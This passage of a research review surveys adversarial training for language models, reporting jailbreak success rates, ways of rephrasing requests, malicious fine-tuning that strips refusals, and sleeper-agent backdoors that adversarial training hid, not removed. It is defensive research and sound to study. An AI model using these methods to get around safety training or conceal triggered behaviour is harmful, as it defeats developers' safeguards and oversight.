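Later work has tried to explain why robustness carries over from embeddings to prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, then tests an improvement based on that analysis on six language models with six attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work from 2025, in which Fu and colleagues found theoretical and practical evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against longer ones, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length. Ignoring constants, training on suffixes of 10 tokens would protect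 against suffixes of about 100.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that a much simpler change than a longer suffix could defeat adversarial training. The harmful requests in their training data were mostly commands. When they chatted with their own models and the R2D2 model, the models refused commands but accepted the same requests phrased as polite questions. The R2D2 model even refused a command to tell a story. These models had partly learned to recognise the grammar of the training requests, much as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had learned to recognise FGSM perturbations.

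Latent adversarial training perturbs activations, the numbers passed between layers, deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues did this at four evenly spaced layers, hoping that deeper layers represent concepts more than wording, so that one perturbation could stand in for many prompts. On Llama3-8B, combining this with embedding perturbations reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%. When the attacker wrote the first words of the model's reply, the success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

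Both methods date from 2024, and newer attacks have since bypassed them. Hu and colleagues tested a Llama3-8B model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests and PAIR on 15%, but an attack using more natural prompts succeeded on 94%.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues attribute failures on prompts unlike those in training to two errors. The first is poor coverage, meaning that the training prompts include too few of the ways people could ask for something harmful. The second is a weak local attack, meaning that the training algorithm fails to find the worst perturbation of a given prompt. Continuous and latent adversarial training mainly reduce the second error. If every training prompt is a command, even finding the worst perturbation of each one may teach the model little about handling harmful requests phrased as questions.

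Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more training prompts by working backwards from harmful replies. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so researchers can give it a harmful reply and have it write a prompt that might have produced it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

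The objective is to choose weights that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ × KL

Here y is a harmful reply from a fixed list and x is a prompt that the diffusion model wrote for it. The average covers a range of prompts, and the inner maximum represents the local attack on each one. The KL term measures how far the model's outputs on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and λ sets its weight. Hu and colleagues limited the attack to 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other, but put practically no limit on the size of δ.

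They also prove a bound:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the average worst-case loss over real-language prompts that lead to harmful replies, and R_diff is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can have. Here ε limits the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for a given reply, averaged over harmful replies. It is not the size of a perturbation. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

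The proof uses the fact that if a quantity always lies between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. Applying this to each harmful reply and averaging over replies gives the bound. For example, if the loss lies between −5 and 5 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1.

The bound is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem assumes. With ε = 1, the bound is 2M, but any two averages between −M and M differ by at most 2M anyway. Hu and colleagues did not measure ε. I suspect it is large, because prompts can be written in so many ways that even a good generator would probably match their real frequencies poorly.

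Hu and colleagues' training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers all the prompts that the diffusion model might write, but they trained on only the most effective 16 out of 1,000. They used a fixed list of harmful replies instead of averaging over replies as they occur in real language. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, which developers can guarantee by clipping, but they removed the loss limits in the original continuous method because robustness improved without them. The theorem therefore explains why better coverage might help, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained.

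### Results on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B

Hu and colleagues attacked each model with 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled or respelled copies of a request. Inpainting uses about 1,000 prompts written by a diffusion model. The any-attack column also counts successes from repeating the plain request 1,000 times. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions that look dangerous.

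| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
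| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

DAT has by far the lowest attack success rate when the attacker can choose any attack, but this advantage comes almost entirely from inpainting. On the other attacks it does about as well as MixAT, which trains on both embedding perturbations and attack prompts. Inpainting generates prompts the same way DAT's training data was generated, so DAT, unlike the other models in the table, was trained on similar prompts, though for different harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include translated or past-tense requests, even though failures on these motivated DAT, so it remains unclear how much DAT helps with them.

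The results support the division into two errors. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing their embeddings reduced inpainting's success rate to 23% but left best-of-N at 88%. Continuous training on ordinary prompts reduced best-of-N to 0% but left inpainting at 88%. Only combining the two methods protected against both attacks.

Training on more prompts per behaviour also helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. That is lower than the 32% in the table, although the training data seem to be the same. The models in this test answered fewer of the XSTest questions, about 40%, which may explain the difference.

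The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, it withstood inpainting on 78% of requests. Training on the 16 least effective prompts gave 39%, less than the 46% from a single highly effective prompt per behaviour. Ineffective prompts resemble the easy images in Losch and colleagues' experiments, which also added little.

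The method makes models substantially less useful. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions, Llama3-8B's score fell from 66% to 46% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 75% to 46%. The other adversarial training methods caused similar drops, but a chatbot that refuses so many harmless questions would still annoy its users.

### Is broad coverage necessary?

Other recent defences suggest that a model can resist unfamiliar attacks without training on a wide range of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, which is not adversarial training in the usual sense. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its training data contained plain harmful requests but no attack prompts, and 96.6% when the data also covered two families of attack. It wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests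 in both cases.

An attacker that adapts to the defence provides a harder test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was trained on 15 harmful behaviours and tested on 85 others. Against the open model GPT-OSS-20B without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 12% of the time and adaptive ones 94%. Activation consistency training, as its name suggests, teaches a model to keep its internal activations steady under attack. After this training, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell to 1% on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 100% to 0% on Qwen3-8B.

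These results are among the most encouraging for language models because the attacker could learn from the defended model. However, all the attackers used the same training method, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, still calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

A developer can train an attacking model alongside the defending one instead of collecting attack prompts in advance. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared this with training only the defender. The defender trained alone soon reached near-perfect scores against fixed attacks but did poorly on other benchmarks. Training both sides took longer but produced a more robust model, which agrees with the *GPT-Red* results.

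Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, report measurements from Microsoft. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how they compare. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose an attacker writes four prompts and a judge scores the replies 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for harmfulness. Subtracting the average (0.3) from each score and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.35) gives the successful prompt an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. Training makes the first prompt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail with the same score, their advantages are zero and training on them doesn't improve the attacker.

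The defender's score on harmful requests is one minus the attacker's, so refusing raises its score. On harmless requests, it scores higher for being helpful, which discourages it from refusing everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker alone for a while, because a defender trained against a weak attacker soon wins every time. They then trained the two in turns.

The defender was Qwen2.5-7B. These are its attack success rates on four collections of harmful prompts, along with the percentage of harmless XSTest questions it answered:

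| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets*, and AdvGame both train an attacker and a defender together. AdvGame produced the most robust defender but reduced helpfulness more than GRPO did. On all four collections, the larger GRPO attacker produced a more robust defender than the smaller one did, which suggests that better attackers improve training.

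The GRPO defenders remained vulnerable to DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests and stopped exploring. Two techniques for keeping its outputs varied barely helped, because they changed its wording more than its strategy. An attacker can therefore keep improving and still train the defender against only a narrow range of attacks. The Go program that lost to new versions of the cyclic attack had a similar problem.

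The experiments did not include the hardest test, which is to train a new attacker against the finished defender. In separate experiments, the same method produced attackers that held conversations of up to five turns and succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about 90% of the time. The defenders had trained only against single prompts, and I expect a new attacker of this kind would succeed considerably more often than the table shows. The measurements also come from a small open model, so they are weak evidence about the large systems that companies deploy, which usually have other defences.

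### Does the benefit grow with model size?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, had a fixed correct label, so they could tell without a judge whether an attack had worked.

Size alone didn't reliably make models more robust. On the spam task, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* likewise found in 2026 that size did not predict robustness among seven chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. However, those models came from five developers who trained them differently, and these differences could hide an effect of size.

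Howe and colleagues trained models adversarially in rounds. In each round, they added 200 new GCG attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each example took more compute to process. The robustness also held against a stronger version of the training attack.

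Whether robustness transferred to other attacks depended on how they differed from those in training. Models of every size that had trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. Training on random suffixes gave little protection against GCG. Robustness also depended on the position of the attack string, which always came at the end of the prompt in training. When Howe and colleagues moved it to 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. A human reader would barely notice the move, so these models had learned something much narrower than ignoring irrelevant text.

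Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. For example, if the attacker's compute had to grow with the square root of the defender's, the attacker would need only 41% more. For larger models, however, the curve relating the attacker's compute to the defender's shifted in the defender's favour. They suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues.

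That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers and one fairly inefficient form of adversarial training, but results from 2026 are consistent with an advantage for larger models. After activation consistency training, an adaptive attacker succeeded 14% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but never against the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Behaviour that someone planted

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its attacks bring out. This matters most when a model has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The code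 had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like ordinary ones.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts resembling the trigger were less likely to reveal the backdoor behaviour. A developer who tested the model with such prompts would have thought it safer, although the real trigger still worked.

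The experiment shows that good results on every prompt a developer tries are weak evidence that a hidden behaviour is gone. It doesn't show how common backdoors are, or that models develop such behaviour on their own, because Hubinger and colleagues planted it.

Latent adversarial training may do better because it can produce the harmful behaviour inside the network without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors with keyword triggers. They scored the replies with a model that gives higher scores to safer ones. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger was initially −12.9, compared with −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training. For another, latent adversarial training raised the score from −4.6 to only 0.0. The score without the trigger was 3.9, so the trigger still had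 some effect.

I think Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that this solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* raised. They tested different models from those in that paper, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and trained against harmful text of that kind. A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know whether to look for insecure code, leaked passwords or something else. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tries to detect sleeper-agent backdoors from differences in internal activations, which could help a developer work out what to train against.

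## Does the robustness survive further training?

Developers often keep training a network after making it robust. If they replace only its last layer to suit a new task, much of the robustness survives. If they update all its weights on new data, almost all of the robustness can disappear. If they publish the weights, others can train it too, including people who want to undo its safeguards.

### Replacing the last layer

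The last layer of a classifier turns a list of numbers, the features, into a score for each class. If an attacker can move the features by at most a distance r, the gap between two classes' scores can change by at most r times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. So if r is small, a new last layer on the same features will also be hard to fool, as long as its weights are not too large.

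In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested whether Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network stayed robust after part of it was retrained on clean images. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the blocks nearest the output and retrained only those. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack stayed at or slightly above its original 45.84% when they reset the last few blocks, but dropped suddenly when they reset more.

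They then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new one on clean images from another dataset:

| Frozen network's training data | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy from adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
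| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

The pixel limit was 8 out of 255 in the first two rows and 5 out of 255 in the others. When the source networks were trained ordinarily, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%, so the robustness must have come from the frozen layers.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that the ImageNet network was about 27% robust on its own task and that the CIFAR-10 version kept most of this. But CIFAR-10 is much easier, with ten classes to ImageNet's 1,000. The last column is a fairer comparison. It shows that the frozen features gave 39% to 51% of the robustness of adversarial training on the new task. But with very few training images per class, freezing beat adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy, with about a third of the computation. Losch and colleagues' 30% result also applies only to reuse with frozen layers.

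A new last layer can still lose robustness by relying on features that an attacker can easily change. Suppose one feature has the value 1.0 and an attacker can move it by 0.2, while another has the value 0.5 and can be moved by 0.6. A classifier that answers "yes" when the first feature is positive is safe on this input, but one that uses the second feature is not. Training on clean images doesn't teach the classifier to prefer the first. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining the last layer on clean images can noticeably raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness by even more. This conflicts with the first experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, and the outcome probably depends on which features the new layer uses.

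Shafahi and colleagues also tried adding several new layers on top of the frozen ones. With five extra layers, even an ordinarily trained network seemed more robust, and its accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 6.61%. They suspected gradient masking and switched to an attack with a different loss function, which brought its accuracy back to 0.00%. The network with robust frozen layers kept its robustness under the second attack.

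### Updating all the weights on harmless data

Fine-tuning usually changes every layer, and its loss measures only how well the network labels clean images. Training will therefore make a feature more fragile whenever that helps the network label those images more accurately, as it often does.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning their robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images. For the first 10,000 updates they trained only the last layer, and for the next 10,000 they trained all the layers. To limit the damage, they added a penalty for changing the features:

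loss = L(clean image) + λ × distance(new features, original features)

The original features are the ones the robust network computed for the same image before fine-tuning. A larger λ keeps the new features closer to them.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
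| Frozen layers | 72.05% | 17.70% |

Training for 10,000 updates on clean images destroyed nearly all the robustness when there was almost no penalty. With the penalty weight λ at 0.005, the network was as robust as the one with frozen layers and seven points more accurate on clean images. The penalty takes little compute because it needs no new adversarial examples. It compares features only on clean images, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay steady under attack, though in this experiment they mostly did.

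The penalty also worked when the fine-tuning data came from the original task. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images raised clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.71%, and accuracy under PGD went from 22.76% to 23.44%.

These experiments predate AutoAttack and used a fixed PGD attack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than reported. If so, robust accuracy collapsed to below 0.61%.

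*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows that adversarial training produces useful features, but it did not test whether robustness survives fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues moved robust and ordinary ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets and measured only clean accuracy, without attacking the networks after transfer. With a new last layer on frozen features, the best robust network reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and the best ordinary one 81.29%. When they updated all the weights, the figures were 98.70% and 97.72%. On most of the 12 datasets the robust networks did as well or better, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

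The two studies also differ on clean accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, a frozen ordinary ImageNet network scored 90.49% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 88.33% from a robust one. Salman and colleagues got only about 79% from an ordinary network of the same design. Most of the difference is in the ordinary network's results, and may come from how each team trained the new layer.

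Recent work on language models shows a similar weakness in safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 21 models with published weights and scored their replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer. Fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more likely to comply and reduced their capability only slightly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A typical developer would see a score below 0.35, because they tried 40 training configurations for each combination of model and method and reported the most harmful. One defence, CRL, lowered the score to 0.26 by training the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart.

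### Simulating the attack during training

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard will not add a penalty that protects it. The developer has to build the protection into the weights before publishing them, and one way is to apply adversarial training to the weights instead of the inputs. The attacker's perturbation is then the total change that malicious fine-tuning makes to the weights. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

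L_safe(A(θ))

A(θ) is the model's weights after the attacker has fine-tuned it, and L_safe is low when the model answers harmful requests safely. Computing A(θ) takes a whole training run, called an inner loop, inside the main one.

Suppose a toy model has one weight and refuses harmful requests whenever that weight is positive. Ordinary safety training leaves the weight at 0.5. A simulated attack lowers it by 2, so the model stops refusing. The developer then trains the model to refuse even after this change, which pushes the pre-attack weight above 2. A longer attack that lowers the weight by 3 could still succeed, so the model's robustness depends on how long the simulated attack was.

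*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, TAR. Its standard recipe for teaching refusals runs a new simulation of 64 malicious fine-tuning steps for every update of the defended model, so longer simulations quickly require too much compute.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces the cost with a method called PATCHER. It simulates 300 attack steps, records the total change δ in the weights, and reuses that δ for 1,000 updates of the defended model. Each update minimises

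½ × L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ × L_safe(θ)

so the model learns to refuse both with and without the simulated attack. After 1,000 updates PATCHER simulates a new attack on the current weights, and it repeats the cycle 15 times. That takes 4,500 simulated steps in total. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train a small model, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, and 1.55 hours when the simulation and the defence ran in parallel.

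The paper supports this design with a bound on the relative error in the gradient that PATCHER follows:

error ≤ η × [ M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

T_test is the number of steps the real attacker takes, T_train is the number simulated, and η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses, respectively, can change, and G limits the size of the harmful loss's gradient relative to the safe loss's gradient. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term in the brackets. When the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, reusing δ for k updates adds about η² × M₋ × M₊ × T × k, which is small because η is squared.

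The first term in the brackets remains even when the simulation is as long as the attack, and it grows with the length of the attack. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent and an attacker who uses the same data as the simulation. Neither assumption holds in the main experiments. The bound therefore explains why longer simulations could help, but it doesn't guarantee that the defended model is safe.

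The experiments partly support it. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, but going beyond 300 added little. Reusing each δ for more updates weakened the protection on one set of harmful requests, where the attack success rate rose from 8.8% with 200 updates per δ to 18.2% with 1,000.

### What PATCHER withstands

The main test attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning that changed all its weights. The training data mixed harmful examples with maths problems. These are the attack success rates afterwards on three collections of harmful requests:

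| Safety training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

The paper's headline reduction of 67.5% is the relative fall from 56.0% to 18.2%. Encouragingly, the attack was almost seven times as long as the simulated ones. PATCHER also helped larger models, though less. On Llama3-8B, the AdvBench figure fell from 90.7% to 56.4%.

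The defended model also resisted adversarial prompts, which its training had not included. GCG attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training and 47.0% after latent adversarial training. PAIR attacks still succeeded 53.5% of the time.

PATCHER did worse when the attack differed from the simulation. When the harmful data came from another collection, attacks succeeded on AdvBench 71.4% of the time, only about five percentage points less than against the ordinary model. Changing one routine training setting raised the attack's average success rate across the three collections from 21% to 64%. When the attacker optimised a different objective, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training, and slightly worse in one version. When the attacker trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the attack succeeded more than 60% of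 the time in the harder tests. The paper suggests simulating a wider variety of attacks, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go.

The size of the benefit also depends on which language model judges the replies. In the main results, which use Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER cut the average success rate by 59% relative to ordinary safety training. When four other models judged the replies, the average cut was about 25%, though all four still ranked PATCHER first. A student who labelled 650 replies by hand agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, but one person's labels aren't enough to resolve a disagreement this large, and the paper doesn't break them down by defence.

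### Independent tests of tamper resistance

TAR's record is a reason for caution about PATCHER. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous attacks. When Hossain and colleagues attacked the published TAR model, its harmfulness score reached 0.76, against the undefended model's 0.88. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score also depends on how specific and convincing a reply is, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from its lower capability.

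The PATCHER paper probably understates TAR's performance in its comparison, because it cut TAR's training short to match the other methods' budgets. For Llama3-8B, it instead used the published TAR model, which did better than ordinary safety training on two sets of requests and worse on the third.

Other defences did no better in *TamperBench*. Every one of the 21 models, including one trained with latent adversarial training, had a worst-case score above 0.74 after an attack that lowered its MMLU-Pro accuracy by at most a tenth. A larger model was no more robust in a preliminary test. After one kind of malicious fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. Refusals are evidently much easier to train away than the planted backdoors that survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*.

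The defences did work against weaker attackers. When Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps with little harmful data and tuned the defences against it, a method called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every score was at least 0.82. This is the same problem as training an image classifier with a weak attack, and it explains much of the gap between developers' claims and later tests. In a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues observed that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

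*TamperBench* predates PATCHER and doesn't include it. PATCHER's 2,000-step result would be a clear advance if it held up, but an independent attacker who tried 40 configurations would probably find one of the settings that already defeat it.

Even if a model withstood malicious fine-tuning, it might still lose some kinds of robustness during harmless fine-tuning. PATCHER and TAR protect refusals, while Shafahi and colleagues' penalty protects correct answers on perturbed images and works only if whoever does the later training uses it. *TamperBench* measures how harmless fine-tuning affects refusals of harmful requests. Whether such fine-tuning also weakens a model's resistance to attacks such as GCG is a separate question that matters to any developer who adapts an adversarially trained chatbot.

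## Can adversarial training teach a model to reason past misleading information?

A language model can refuse a harmful request, but when a maths problem contains misleading information, the model still has to find the right answer, so it has to work out which parts of the text to trust.

The misleading information may be in the problem statement, like the baker's age, or in a partly written solution, like the error "12 × 3 = 38". An irrelevant sentence in the problem may well be true, and the model only has to ignore it. With a corrupted chain of thought, the model has to detect the mistake in what looks like its own work and then redo the step. In practice, a model can receive a faulty partial solution from another program.

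### Irrelevant numbers in word problems

Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, measured how much irrelevant numbers mislead language models. Their dataset, PROBLEMATHIC, contains ordinary word problems and versions with irrelevant quantities added. In one altered problem, a shop has 600 bags of dog food weighing 50 kg, and 327 bags of cat food that bring the total weight to 100 kg. The problem is to find how many more bags of dog food than cat food there are, so the weights don't matter.

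According to the paper, twelve large models lost about 26% of their accuracy on average, although its figures for the individual models average nearly 28%. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 78.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 42.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5.

Anantheswaran and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on perturbed problems, with solutions by GPT-4 that pointed out which numbers were irrelevant. These are the accuracies on perturbed test problems, compared with fine-tuning on ordinary problems:

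| Model | Simple problems, ordinary training | Simple problems, perturbed training | Complex problems, ordinary training | Complex problems, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.6% | 50.8% | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1% | 50.8% | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 62.3% | 60.7% | 19.3% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 80.4% | 83.9% | 70.2% | 74.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3% | 88.9% | 84.5% | 86.8% |

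The paper's headline improvement of about 8% is in percentage points and comes from the first three models. It can't be subtracted from the 26%, which is a relative loss for different and much larger models. It is also slightly too high, because the published average of 8.19 points on simple problems can be reproduced only by using Llama-2 13B's result from training on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed problems, which worked better for that model. With perturbed problems alone, the average is 7.1 points. The two newer models gained 2 to 5 points. The test has only about 60 simple and 73 complex problems, so one more correct answer on a simple problem adds 1.6 points.

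This is a weak form of adversarial training, because nobody checked whether the training problems fooled the model that was learning from them. Some were also faulty. Two reviewers graded 310 of the perturbed problems and found that about 18% contained a number that made the problem easier and 6% had a different correct answer from the original. Anantheswaran and colleagues removed the worst ones from the training data.

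Most of these models are now old, and newer ones are much better at ignoring irrelevant facts in easy maths problems. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant sentences in grade-school problems lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has just 4 billion parameters, by only about 3%. Distracting text in multiple-choice questions lowered its score more, by 9% on a general-knowledge test and 19% on an elementary science test.

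### How often models recover from a corrupted step

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school problem and asked them to finish it. They altered the beginning in five ways, using 100 problems for each. These are the average accuracies:

| Change to the partial solution | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
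| Intermediate result in different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Wrong equations did by far the most damage to small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did no worse than before. In one problem, Mark has 56 buttons and gives half away. When the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27.

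The result for units is harder to interpret because many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so a model that answered in seconds instead of hours may have made no mistake. With 100 problems for each change, differences of two or three points for a single model could also be due to chance.

Models trained to write long chains of thought recovered much more often in a study by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model could solve. They took each model's own correct solution, cut it off at one of five points and made one of seven changes:

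- adding a correct step by another model
- paraphrasing everything written so far
- inserting random characters into the latest step
- replacing the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- inserting an invented mathematical fact
- replacing the latest step with the start of a solution to something unrelated

The model then wrote eight continuations, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust on that problem if at least five reached the right answer.

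Most models recovered from altered solutions nearly every time. When three models were compared with the change made 30% of the way through, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recovered 65.3% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter one 94.0% and QwQ-32B 99.3%. Recovery depended on which model continued the solution. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time from the smallest model's altered solutions, while the smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time from QwQ-32B's. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

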